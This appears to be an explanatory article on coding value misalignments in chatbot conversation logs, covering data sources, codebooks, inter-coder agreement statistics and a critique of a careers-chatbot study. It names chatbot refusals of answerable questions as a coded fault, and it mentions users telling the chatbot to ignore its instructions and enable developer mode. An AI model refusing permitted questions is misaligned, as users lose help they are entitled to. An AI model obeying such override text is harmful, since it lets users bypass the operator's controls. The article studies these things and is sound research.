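# Finding value misalignments in chatbot conversation logs: methods, coding schemes and reliability

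## What researchers look for in chat logs and how agreement between coders is measured

Chat log analysis is the study of stored conversations between people and a chatbot already in use. Researchers read the conversations, or have a language model read them, and mark each place where a feature of interest occurs. One such feature is value misalignment, a feature of a chatbot's reply that undermines a value relevant to the conversation, such as truthfulness, sensitivity or the user's autonomy. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce bad replies, can find the same faults but cannot measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

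Studies of this kind usually report percentages, such as the share of replies that ignore something painful the user has just shared. These percentages depend heavily on whose conversations the researchers had and what instructions the coders followed. They also depend on who did the coding, because a second coder with the same instructions might mark different replies.

### What a chat log contains

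In its simplest form, a chat log is a table. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses the account histories of 36 undergraduates at a US university. Each row contains a user identifier, a conversation title, a conversation identifier, a time stamp, the student's text and the model's reply. A text and its reply form a turn, and the turns in a conversation form a session. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) that a ChatGPT account export also includes the name of the model behind each reply, the user's ratings of replies and any uploaded files.

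Sometimes researchers have to reconstruct the sessions. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that began as 2.7 million separate turns. The researchers matched the turns by conversation history, internet address and browser details to form about a million conversations. Even a complete log doesn't show what the user did after closing the window or whether they believed the reply.

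### Three routes to a log

The organisation that runs a chatbot has the fullest record of its conversations. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, had all 16,908 sessions that people held in February and March 2024 with the career-counselling chatbot of a European public employment service. Such a log covers all users, not just volunteers, so a rate computed from all of it describes the service as a whole in those months. But outsiders can rarely check the work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, attribute commercial vendors' reluctance to release logs to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be made public, so it repeats its analyses on WildChat to give others results they can test.

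Two public collections each contain about a million chatbot conversations. Zhao and colleagues built the first through a public website that offered free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 without an account. Users first had to agree, on two successive screens, to the collection and publication of their chats. The release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Zheng and colleagues built the second from conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, on a site where visitors could chat with one model or with two side by side. Visitors consented through the terms of use. Each record in this second collection includes the model's name, a language tag and the result from OpenAI's automatic moderation tool for every message.

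The users of such sites are unusual. Zhao and colleagues expect many of their users to come from the IT community, and they suspect that anonymity attracts people who want to discuss topics they would avoid under their own names. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Some of the traffic may not be human conversation. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches. The later and larger WildChat-4.8M has such irregular spikes in traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only its conversations from before September 2024.

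Researchers filter conversations before coding them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removes those that ended in an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then draws 100,000 of the rest at random. This filtering is sensible, but it excludes failures in which the chatbot wrongly refuses a fair question in its first reply.

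The remaining way to get logs is to ask users to donate them. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their data and share it, which yielded 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns and lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours for 300 of the heaviest users in WildChat-4.8M. Karnam and colleagues also point to the observer effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is recording them. WildChat users know from the start that others may read their chats, whereas most donors wrote theirs long before anyone asked for them. Donation can also reach people whom the public sites miss. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India,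 Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

Most people decline to donate their chat logs. In the donation study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible participants (about 27%) finished and handed over their ChatGPT history. People who donate also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who donated their logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with participants who kept theirs. The donors were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The study models each participant's probability of donating and adjusts its results accordingly, but most log studies lack the data to do this. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose an unrepresentative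 group, 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Rates from their logs can't be generalized to all users.

### Misalignment, error, policy violation and harm

The term "value misalignment" has no settled meaning. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research papers on value alignment and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were missing from some papers. The most workable definition for coding a log comes from Motnikar and colleagues, who define a value as a conception of what is desirable and a value misalignment as a characteristic of an output that undermines a core value. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the employment service's centre opens on Sundays and the chatbot wrongly says it does. The misalignment is incorrectness, which undermines the value of truthfulness.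 In another, a user writes "Hi!" and the chatbot answers "Dear Sir". The coders record this as excessive politeness, a misalignment with courtesy, even though the reply contains nothing false.

A factual error is one of many ways to undermine a value. A policy violation is a breach of a rule that the provider or some other authority has written down. The moderation tags in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, mark sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, whatever the conversation was about. A reply may break these rules without undermining anything the user cares about, as when an adult asks for an explicit story and gets one. Conversely, a moderation filter would not flag "It's never too late!", which Motnikar and colleagues coded as overoptimism in a careers chatbot.

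Harm happens to a person, mostly outside the log. The "adverse effect" that Motnikar and colleagues' coders recorded for each misalignment was their own reading of what was wrong with the reply for the user, for instance that it was too formal for the context. They did not observe an injury. Moore and colleagues could discuss harm only because the users, their families and in some cases journalists had reported it separately.

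A single reply can contain a factual error, a policy violation and a value misalignment, and can also lead to harm. Suppose a woman tells a careers chatbot that she has epilepsy, has just lost her job and would like to drive a bus. The chatbot answers that epilepsy is no obstacle, that she can stop her tablets if they make her drowsy, and that it is never too late for a new start. The first claim is a factual error wherever licensing rules bar people with epilepsy from driving buses. The advice about tablets breaks the provider's policy if that policy forbids individual medical advice. Under Motnikar and colleagues' codes, the reply undermines truthfulness (incorrectness) and constructiveness (overoptimism), and a coder might well add sensitivity because the reply ignores the lost job. Harm follows if she stops the tablets and has a seizure, but the log would probably never show it. Without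 the advice about tablets, the reply would no longer violate the policy, but the factual error and value misalignment would remain. If the chatbot also got the licensing rules right but kept its breezy tone, only the value misalignment would remain.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) left values out of *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, their study of programmers working with AI coding assistants, because they thought chat logs could not reliably supply the evidence needed to assess values. They counted a misalignment only where the programmer visibly objected. This rule makes the coder's task much easier, but it misses every case in which the user did not bother to complain or did not notice the problem, for example because they believed a false answer.

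### Codebooks

Coders work from a codebook, a written list of codes with definitions and examples. Moore and colleagues' codebook has 28 codes, including one for chatbot messages that claim or imply sentience. Each code comes with up to twelve example messages and an explanation of why each message fits or does not fit. The counter-examples are especially useful because coders seldom disagree about obvious cases.

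Researchers using a deductive approach fix their codes in advance, from a theory or an existing instrument. Those using an inductive approach start with no codes and create them as they read the material, as McKinlay and colleagues did with their papers. Most log studies mix the two. Moore and colleagues took initial ideas from psychiatric rating scales and others from reading the logs. Motnikar and colleagues took the concept of a value from an engineering standard but identified specific values by reading randomly drawn conversations.

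When researchers fix their codes in advance, different teams can apply the same list to different chatbots and compare results, but coders who use only that list tend to miss faults that nobody foresaw. Codes drawn from the data fit it closely, sometimes too closely. If a team rewrites its definitions after each round of disagreement, its coders will agree better on the conversations that prompted the rewriting, so a fair test of agreement requires conversations that were not used to write the codebook.

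### The unit of coding

A team must also decide whether each code applies to a message, an output, a turn or a whole session. Karnam and colleagues coded the topic once per conversation, human-like language once per message, and the chatbot's role (assistant, advisor or companion) once per turn, because the role can change during a conversation.

Coders can read more of a conversation than the part they code. Motnikar and colleagues coded single outputs but had their coders evaluate them across entire conversations. Moore and colleagues showed their coders the target message and the three before it. Tang and colleagues had a language model read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. With too little context, coders can't detect some misalignments at all, such as a reply that looks fine in isolation but repeats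 a suggestion the user has already turned down.

The choice of unit also changes the reported rate. In Karnam and colleagues' data, users disclosed personal information in 22% of turns but in 35% of conversations. Longer conversations are more likely to contain at least one instance of any behaviour, so a difference between two chatbots' per-conversation rates may mainly reflect how long people talk to them. Counting by reply can count the same lapse more than once. When the careers chatbot lost track of something important that the user had said, Motnikar and colleagues' coders marked that lapse in each reply it affected.

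### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement between two coders is percent agreement, the share of items they coded the same way. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on measurement in health research, uses invented data to show how this measure misleads. Observers A and B each say "yes" to 20 of 100 cases, with ten cases in common. Observer C says "no" to every case. A agrees with B on 80% of cases and with C on 80% too, even though C exercised no judgement.

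Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two coders, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is how often two coders would agree if each kept their own rate of using each code but chose independently of the other. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the York example, A and B score 0.37, and A and C score 0.00.

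In a case closer to chat logs, two coders read 1,000 outputs for signs of condescension. Each flags 20, including 10 that both flag. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither flags, so Po is 0.98. Each flags 2% and passes 98%, so Pe is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. The table compares this code with one that applies to half of all outputs and has the same number of disagreements.

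| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
| Observed agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96.08% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The difference comes from how much disagreement chance would have produced. Two people flagging at random would disagree on 500 outputs with the common code, but on only about 39 with the rare code, because both would mark nearly every output "no." The coders' 20 disagreements are therefore 4% of the number expected by chance for the common code and about half for the rare one.

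Real data give almost the same result. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors on the user turns in WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of turns and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. These figures imply that the detectors agree on about 93% of turns, with a kappa of about 0.49.

Statisticians have called this behaviour of kappa a paradox, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* traces the discussion to a 1990 article by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, complained that researchers who tag language data had largely neglected it. The York notes show how strong the effect is. Suppose each coder is right 95% of the time on both true cases and other items, which the notes describe as a very strong assumption. The two coders will then agree on 90.5% of items however common the code is. But by the York formula, kappa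 falls from 0.81 when half the items are true cases to 0.61 when a tenth are and 0.25 when one in fifty is, even though the coders are just as accurate.

Tang and colleagues took this as a reason to report percent agreement instead of kappa. Their reasoning has some merit, but a low kappa for a rare code is also informative. In the worked example, both coders flagged only 10 of the 30 outputs that at least one of them flagged. That should worry anyone who wants to know which replies were condescending, and it isn't visible in the 98% agreement figure. For rare codes, the four counts at the top of the table are more informative than either summary figure.

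Kappa estimates are also imprecise for rare codes. With the standard error formula in the York notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.71 for the rare code above and from 0.94 to 0.98 for the common code. The usual verbal labels don't show this difference in precision. On the scale of Landis and Koch, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The rare code's interval spans three labels, and the same page describes the bands as only a guide.

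Kappa also depends on which items the coders are tested on. The same coders will get a higher kappa on a sample deliberately enriched with likely cases than on the log as a whole, as explained in the University of York notes. Enrichment is often the only practical option, since a random sample of 500 outputs might contain two or three real cases. But the resulting kappa applies only to that sample and should not be compared with one from a random sample.

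### More than two coders

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several coders. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) sets out the calculation, which starts by finding, for each item, the share of all possible pairs of coders that agree. If only two of three coders flag an output, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores a third. Po is the average score over all items. To calculate Pe, Fleiss' kappa pools the codes of all coders into one overall rate for each code.

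Pooling the coders' flagging rates lowers the coefficient when one coder is stricter than the other. Suppose one coder flags 70 of 100 outputs and the other flags 30, all of them among those 70. They agree on 60 outputs. Cohen's kappa, which uses each coder's own rate to calculate chance agreement, is 0.31. With pooled rates, the coefficient is 0.20. The lower figure seems the better measure if the aim is a codebook that anyone could apply.

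Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is again calculated from pooled codes. In the rare-code example, it also comes to about 0.49. Alpha works with any number of coders, allows for items that some coders skipped, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. This weighting suits severity scales, where confusing "mild" with "severe" is a bigger mistake than confusing "mild" with "moderate". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think such weighted coefficients may suit many language-coding tasks better than kappa does, though they concede that the weights make the result even harder to interpret.

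Some researchers don't accept that agreement coefficients belong in the study of values. Motnikar and colleagues rejected them and instead had the coders discuss until they agreed.

### Why agreement is not validity

High agreement shows that coders apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule measures what it is meant to measure. Karnam and colleagues studied how often people treat ChatGPT as if it were human. Their coders looked for signs including the word "you" addressed to the chatbot, politeness markers such as "please", slang and greetings. The human coders reached a kappa of 0.85, and the study found signs of this behaviour in 22.5% of user messages. Of those messages, 71.7% contained a second-person pronoun. Two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a message contains "you", but their agreement doesn't show whether someone who types "can you shorten this paragraph"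 sees the chatbot as a person. Karnam and colleagues hedge, writing that participants "seem to" anthropomorphise the system.

Researchers who code for values may also be tempted to improve agreement in ways that make the codes less valid. A team can raise its kappa for "dismissiveness" by redefining it as the absence of the phrase "I'm sorry to hear that". The coders would then agree almost perfectly, but they would label a curt, useful reply as dismissive and accept an empty one that contained the phrase. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the coding, for example from users' own accounts of how a reply struck them, which logs rarely include.

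### Precision, recall and prevalence

When a language model does the coding, researchers usually treat human judgement as the standard and describe the model's errors using precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the model flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are real cases.

If 200 of the 10,000 outputs in a log are condescending, the prevalence is 2%. A model coder that flags 300 outputs, 150 of them correctly, has a precision of 50% (150 of 300) and a recall of 75% (150 of 200). It judges 98% of all outputs correctly, even though half its flags are wrong. A model that flagged nothing would also be 98% accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare code.

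Precision, like kappa, falls as a code gets rarer. The model in this example wrongly flags only about 1.5% of the harmless outputs, but there are 9,800 of them, so it produces about 150 false positives. If 20% of outputs were condescending and the model made errors at the same rates, its precision would be about 92%.

Precision is far easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to read the flagged items. Two researchers on Moore and colleagues' team read all 81 messages that their model coder had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69, a precision of 85%. Measuring recall requires searching the unflagged items for cases the model missed. In the example above, 50 missed cases lie among 9,700 unflagged outputs, so a person who read 200 of those could expect to find about one. Many studies therefore report precision but little about recall, which can leave missed cases hidden.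 When Zhao and colleagues read WildChat turns that only one of the two detectors had flagged, most were truly toxic, so each detector had missed real cases that the other caught.

The share of outputs that a model flags is therefore not the same as the prevalence. In the example, the model flags 3% of outputs when the prevalence is 2%. With the same precision but a recall of 40%, it would flag only 1.6%. Researchers who know both precision and recall can correct for this error, but with precision alone they can't tell whether the flagged share is too high or too low.

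## The career-counselling chatbot: finding the ethically sensitive conversations

Motnikar and colleagues studied the log of a careers chatbot that a European employment service launched in early 2024. They withhold the service's name for compliance reasons. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Before the model wrote a reply, the system retrieved relevant entries from databases of jobs, education and training and passed them to the model. Soon after the launch, users complained publicly about false, confusing and biased answers, and much of the criticism concerned gender.

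Anyone could open the chatbot on the service's website and either click a suggested question or type their own. The system detected the user's language, translated the input and replied in the user's language, often with a follow-up question. For privacy reasons, the service collected no demographic data, so the researchers knew nothing about a user beyond what that user had typed.

### From 16,908 sessions to 187

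The 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024 contain 35,641 user inputs, or about two per session. Many of these inputs were no use for studying career advice. People asked how to make lasagna, or told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and enable developer mode. The researchers had the impression that such inputs were more common than genuine questions like "Can I become a doctor at 40?"

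The researchers noticed that genuine questions were more common in certain kinds of session, so they kept only sessions in which the user had not clicked a pre-generated prompt, had not restarted the conversation, had entered more than one prompt and had written in the dominant language, which the researchers also spoke. This left 1,863 sessions with 4,943 inputs, of which 90.9% were genuine.

The researchers then screened these sessions and labelled 187 of them as ethically sensitive. The 593 outputs in those sessions became the material for coding. The screening was part of a larger project in which the researchers also labelled question types, themes, disclosures of personal data and emotional tone. A study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead used a language model for screening.

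| Step | Sessions | Share of all sessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 16,908 | 100% | 35,641 inputs |
| After the four filters | 1,863 | 11.0% | 4,943 inputs |
| After screening for sensitivity | 187 | 1.1% | 593 outputs |

If the chatbot answered each input once, the 593 outputs are about 1.7% of all its replies in those two months.

The 90.9% figure is the filters' precision for genuine inputs. Their recall is unknown, because the researchers give only an impression of how common genuine inputs were in the full log. If 30% of all inputs were genuine, the filters kept about 42% of the genuine ones. If 45% were, the filters kept only 28%. Either way, most of the genuine inputs would be in the discarded sessions.

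### Why the researchers concentrated on these sessions

Motnikar and colleagues wanted to find out which values matter in such conversations and how the chatbot undermines them. They followed Value-Based Engineering, a method for addressing ethical concerns during system design, which advises putting effort where it will have the greatest impact. Jobseekers may be in difficult personal circumstances, and bad advice can seriously harm them. EU law also gives vulnerable people extra consideration. The team also had a practical reason to focus on these conversations, because they considered 1,863 sessions feasible to analyse by hand.

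This is a good way to choose material for a catalogue of faults, because coders can only learn how a chatbot mishandles the mention of a disability from sessions in which someone mentions one. A random draw of 187 sessions from the full log would have contained, on average, only about two of the sessions the researchers coded.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A session counted as ethically sensitive if the user disclosed something about health, disability, migrant status, financial distress or pregnancy, or revealed that they were a minor or elderly. The list was open-ended because some sensitive situations were too rare to foresee. Three researchers met regularly to discuss doubtful cases. They do not report how often they agreed at this stage, or how many of the 187 sessions involved each kind of disclosure.

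The criterion comes from the legal idea of vulnerable subjects, people who are more exposed to harm than others or less able to protect their own interests. The study cites *Vulnerable data subjects*, in which Malgieri and Niklas (2020) found no single definition in EU law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions vulnerable persons in a recital on risk, with children as the only example. The Article 29 Working Party, formerly the EU's advisory body on data protection, added employees, patients, asylum seekers, the elderly and people with mental illness. Other EU laws mention pregnant workers, migrants, people with disabilities and households in energy poverty. The screening list closely matches all these groups combined.

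But the Working Party also applied a broader test, under which a person is vulnerable wherever there is an imbalance of power between them and the organisation that processes their data. A jobseeker who writes to a public employment service could meet that test without disclosing anything. The recitals of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, similarly connect vulnerability with dependence on public benefits and, in migration and asylum cases, on the decisions of public authorities (Oxford University Press blog, 2024). By that standard, the researchers could have labelled a large part of the genuine sessions sensitive, which would have done little to narrow the log.

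Malgieri and Niklas are themselves wary of fixed lists, partly because labelling a group as vulnerable can stigmatise it. They prefer the bioethicist Florencia Luna's account, in which everyone is vulnerable but some people have more layers of vulnerability than others, depending on their status, the time and the place. Galli and Novelli argue that vulnerability is inherent in all human-AI interaction and that its degree depends on the system's design. These may be better theories of vulnerability, but it is hard to see how a coder could apply them to a few lines typed by a stranger, where a disclosure is at least visible.

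A more practical problem with the list is that it leaves out gender, even though gender bias was central to the public criticism of the chatbot. The researchers had a legal basis for including it. Malgieri and Niklas quote a 1983 Council decision, one of the first EU texts to mention vulnerable people, which includes women among those "particularly vulnerable on the labour market". A woman who stated her sex and got stereotyped job suggestions would have entered the sample only if she also mentioned something on the list, such as debts or a pregnancy, or if the researchers used their discretion to include her. The study reports some gendered replies, but its sample is poorly suited to estimating how common they were.

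### Sensitive users, not sensitive replies

Motnikar and colleagues classed a session as sensitive because of something the user wrote, then included every chatbot reply from that session in their sample, however bland. Their abstract is therefore misleading when it describes the sample as "593 ethically sensitive system outputs". If a user asked for the address of an information centre, received it, and only then mentioned that she had diabetes and wanted to retrain as a nurse, the reply with the address would be one of the 593.

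The procedure the researchers used is better for measurement than the one the abstract suggests. They selected conversations based on the user's side, so any percentage of the 593 describes everything the chatbot told this group of users, including the good replies. Selecting replies that looked problematic would have guaranteed a high share of faults.

Disclosure isn't fully separate from the chatbot's replies, though. The chatbot often asked follow-up questions, and a well-chosen one could prompt a disclosure the user would not otherwise have made. A useless first answer could make a user leave before mentioning their illness.

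### What the filters remove

Each of the four filters is a reasonable way to find genuine questions, but each also removes sessions in which the chatbot may have done badly. The study gives one count for all four together, so readers can't tell which filter removed the most sessions.

The language filter conflicts most with the study's purpose. Users wrote in more than fifty languages, and those who wrote in a minority language probably included many migrants, one of the groups the researchers later looked for. The migrants left in the sample are those who could, and chose to, write in the dominant language. The filter also removes most chances to observe translation errors, which could turn a correct database entry into false advice.

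The researchers kept only sessions with more than one prompt, which removed everyone who asked one question and left. A session consisting only of "Can I become a doctor at 40?", their own example of a genuine question, would have been excluded. Some of these users presumably got what they needed, but others may have believed a false answer or given up after the chatbot refused to help. The filter also increases the share of faults that can only occur in longer conversations, such as forgetting what the user said earlier.

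People may restart a conversation because they are idly testing the chatbot, but also because its answers have become confused. Removing restarted sessions may therefore remove some of the worst exchanges. The filter against pre-generated prompts excludes users who began with a suggested question, even if they went on to describe their own situation in detail. Some of these users may have found it hard to put a question into words, so excluding them matters in a service meant for everyone.

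### Vulnerable users who disclose nothing

About 10% of the filtered sessions contained a disclosure that met the criterion. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) states that one in four adults in Europe has a disability. At that rate, about 466 of the 1,863 sessions would have come from disabled users, more than twice the number that contained any relevant disclosure. The chatbot's users were not a representative sample of the population, and many disabilities are irrelevant to a careers question. Still, the screening probably missed most vulnerable users.

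*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a workshop paper on conversational interfaces, describes how people hold back when they expect the other party to judge or stereotype them. This is a familiar problem in career guidance. In *Attitudinal Changes in Self-Disclosure Through Chatbots in Career Guidance*, Shimizu and Kanai (2025) designed a chatbot to encourage vocational students who need accommodations to talk about their difficulties. A jobseeker might be even more reluctant to report depression to the authority that is supposed to find them work.

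*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) indicates what coders miss when users say nothing about themselves. The researchers put health and finance questions to three leading models and had another language model rate the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. In a second experiment, the questions included up to five facts about the user. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings given without the profile.

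The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. A coder who reads a suggestion to retrain as a roofer cannot tell that it is bad advice for a user with vertigo unless the user has mentioned the condition. Coding the other 1,676 filtered sessions would not have solved this problem, because the log does not show such faults. Even in the 187 sensitive sessions, the coders knew only what users had chosen to reveal.

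Some evidence suggests that people would mention the facts that matter. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular users of language models which of 14 facts about themselves they would be most likely to include in a question, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top five lists shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for finance. But the users only ranked facts in a survey, which doesn't show whether they would type any of them into a chatbot run by a public authority.

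### Why the rates do not extend to the whole log

The 593 outputs are far from a random sample of the chatbot's replies. If coders found a certain fault in 119 of them (20%), the rate for the whole log could be anywhere from 0.3%, if no other reply had the fault, to 98.7%, if every other reply did. Both extremes are absurd, but narrowing the range requires further assumptions. The obvious one, that the remaining replies were similar, is hard to defend because of how the 593 were selected.

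The direction of the sample's bias is also unclear. Faults of sensitivity are probably more common in the sample than elsewhere, because a user who mentions an illness gives the chatbot more opportunity to be tactless than one who asks about opening hours. The sensitive sessions were also longer, which gave the chatbot more chances to repeat or contradict itself. They had 3.2 outputs each, compared with about 2.7 inputs per filtered session and 2.1 per session in the full log. But false answers might be more common outside the sample, for instance in translated conversations or those that users restarted in frustration. A rate for the full log may not be useful anyway, because it would include replies to people who were only playing with the chatbot.

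A random sample of a few hundred other sessions from the log, coded in the same way, would have settled much of this. Without it, the percentages apply only to replies from a GPT-3.5 chatbot, in its early months, to people who wrote at least two messages in the dominant language and disclosed a vulnerability. Motnikar and colleagues suggest that developers can use counts like theirs to find and fix the most common faults first. The advice is sound for users like these, but a developer who wanted to rank the faults for all users would need a different sample, because a fault that is common in these 187 sessions could be rare in the other 16,721.

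## The career-counselling chatbot: nine values, 32 misalignments and coding by consensus

To decide what was wrong with the 593 replies, Motnikar and colleagues again used Value-Based Engineering, the design method that had guided their choice of sessions. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, approved the method as the standard IEEE 7000 in June 2021. It has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, according to IEEE's *Value Based Design*. Sarah Spiekermann, who co-wrote the study, was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000.

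The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), recommends the standard to organisations that are planning, specifying or developing a product. The careers study applied one part of the standard, its vocabulary for describing values, to a chatbot that was already running.

### Core values, value qualities and dispositions

That vocabulary has three layers, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, trace to the philosopher Max Scheler. A core value is something that people desire for its own sake and that is central to the setting where they use the system. A value quality is a way the core value shows up in practice, and it can serve or undermine that value. A value disposition is a characteristic of the system that helps or hinders a value. In one of their examples, a fashion shop plans a location-tracking app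 for elderly customers. The core value is helpfulness, one value quality is convenient access to staff, and the value disposition is a big green button that summons a shop assistant.

Motnikar and colleagues kept the first two layers but replaced the third, the disposition, with a short description of the adverse effect on the user. Their "value misalignment" is what the standard's users would call a negative value quality. Their coders therefore recorded a value, a misalignment and an adverse effect for each fault.

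The change makes sense for a log study, because coders can see a reply but not the part of the system that produced it. However, it leaves out the source of the problem, which a developer needs to know to fix it. Motnikar and colleagues guess that stricter instructions to the model might prevent lapses of courtesy, that false answers may come from the job databases rather than the model, and that better tracking of what users have said might reduce forgetting. They didn't test any of these guesses.

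In the careers study, the researchers also changed the method by judging the replies themselves, without asking any users what mattered. In Value-Based Engineering, a broad group of stakeholders normally answers three questions about a planned system: which values it would affect if many people used it, what it would do to their character in the long run, and which personal principles it touches.

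### The first codebook

Five researchers who knew the standard read randomly selected conversations from the log. When a reply seemed poor, they noted the value involved, the misalignment and the adverse effect. The lead researcher refined these notes and grouped them into a preliminary codebook of nine values, each with its own misalignments. The study does not report how many conversations the five read or how often two of them noticed the same fault.

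The researchers started from faults in the chatbot's replies, so a value could enter the codebook only if some reply visibly undermined it. Privacy is not among the nine values, although users told the chatbot about their illnesses and debts. A reply rarely shows what happens to such information afterwards. Fairness and autonomy are also missing.

Spiekermann and Winkler would defend starting without a list of values. They describe an exercise in which one group of students read a list that included privacy, then named privacy as the most important ethical challenge of a shop's tracking app. Another group, which had no list, visited the shop and talked to elderly customers. These students concluded that helpfulness mattered most and that customers cared less about privacy if they got help in return.

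But the full method has a safeguard for what such conversations miss. Analysts fill out each value from the law and the philosophical literature, and organisations must consider existing ethical guidelines and legal rights when they rank their values, so the shop could still rank privacy above helpfulness. Motnikar and colleagues describe no such step, so their nine values are better read as those this chatbot visibly undermined than as a full list of what matters in career advice.

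### The nine values and their misalignments

The final codebook contains 32 misalignments. The study groups the nine values by whether they concern the chatbot's usefulness (truthfulness, helpfulness and constructiveness), respect for the user (courtesy, prudence, sensitivity and attentivity) or language (coherence and clarity).

| Value | Meaning for the careers chatbot | Misalignments |
|---|---|---|
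| Truthfulness | Accurate information that answers the question | Incorrectness (false information); impreciseness (true in general but not in every case); misunderstanding (misreading the input) |
| Helpfulness | Replies that fit what the user wrote | Refusal (of a question it could have answered); irrelevance; misalignment (information that does not suit the user); counterproductivity (the opposite of what the user wanted) |
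| Constructiveness | Useful, realistic information in line with the user's goals | Inadequacy (advice too limited to help); impracticality (advice unlikely to work out); overoptimism (misplaced encouragement); risk negligence (silence about risks and difficulties) |
| Courtesy | Respectful and appropriate language and behaviour | Excessive colloquiality; excessive politeness; excessive phaticity (redundant pleasantries); condescension; disinterest (failure to engage the user) |
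| Prudence | Sound judgement of what matters in the input | Presumptuousness (assuming undisclosed characteristics); misattribution (taking a characteristic for an interest); pedantry (concern about irrelevant details) |
| Sensitivity | Recognition of disclosures and a fitting response | Dismissiveness (ignoring a key or sensitive disclosure); tactlessness (handling it badly); tone-deafness (missing the emotional undertone) |
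| Attentivity | Keeping track of important information | Forgetting user input; forgetting own output (repetition); forgetting conversation flow |
| Coherence | Consistent language within and between replies | Logical inconsistency; register inconsistency (shifts of formality or style); interactive inconsistency (such as a greeting in mid-conversation) |
| Clarity | Language that is easy to understand | Semantic unclarity (unclear words); syntactic unclarity (unclear sentence structure); excessive information; insufficient information |

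Confusingly, one of the misalignments under helpfulness is itself named "misalignment".

Developers of language models often aim for replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The nine values divide those aims more finely. The codebook separates helpfulness from constructiveness because a reply can fit the user's question and still be useless if the plan it recommends is unlikely to work. The codes under sensitivity likewise distinguish a chatbot that ignores a disclosure from one that responds to it clumsily.

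### Three replies, coded

In one conversation, a user expressed an interest in nursing and the chatbot assumed the user was female. The value is prudence, the misalignment is presumptuousness, and the adverse effect is that the chatbot attributed a characteristic to the user that they had not disclosed. The coders did not need to know the user's sex, since the reply would be presumptuous even if the guess were right.

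Another reply began "I'm sorry to hear that you have mental health problems" and, in the same sentence, moved on to the user's search for a new career. The coders coded this as condescension, which falls under courtesy and means language that seems kind but patronises the user. This case is harder to judge because the chatbot acknowledged the disclosure, and a reply that ignored it might have counted as dismissive. A second coder could reasonably have chosen tactlessness, which falls under sensitivity, or found no fault.

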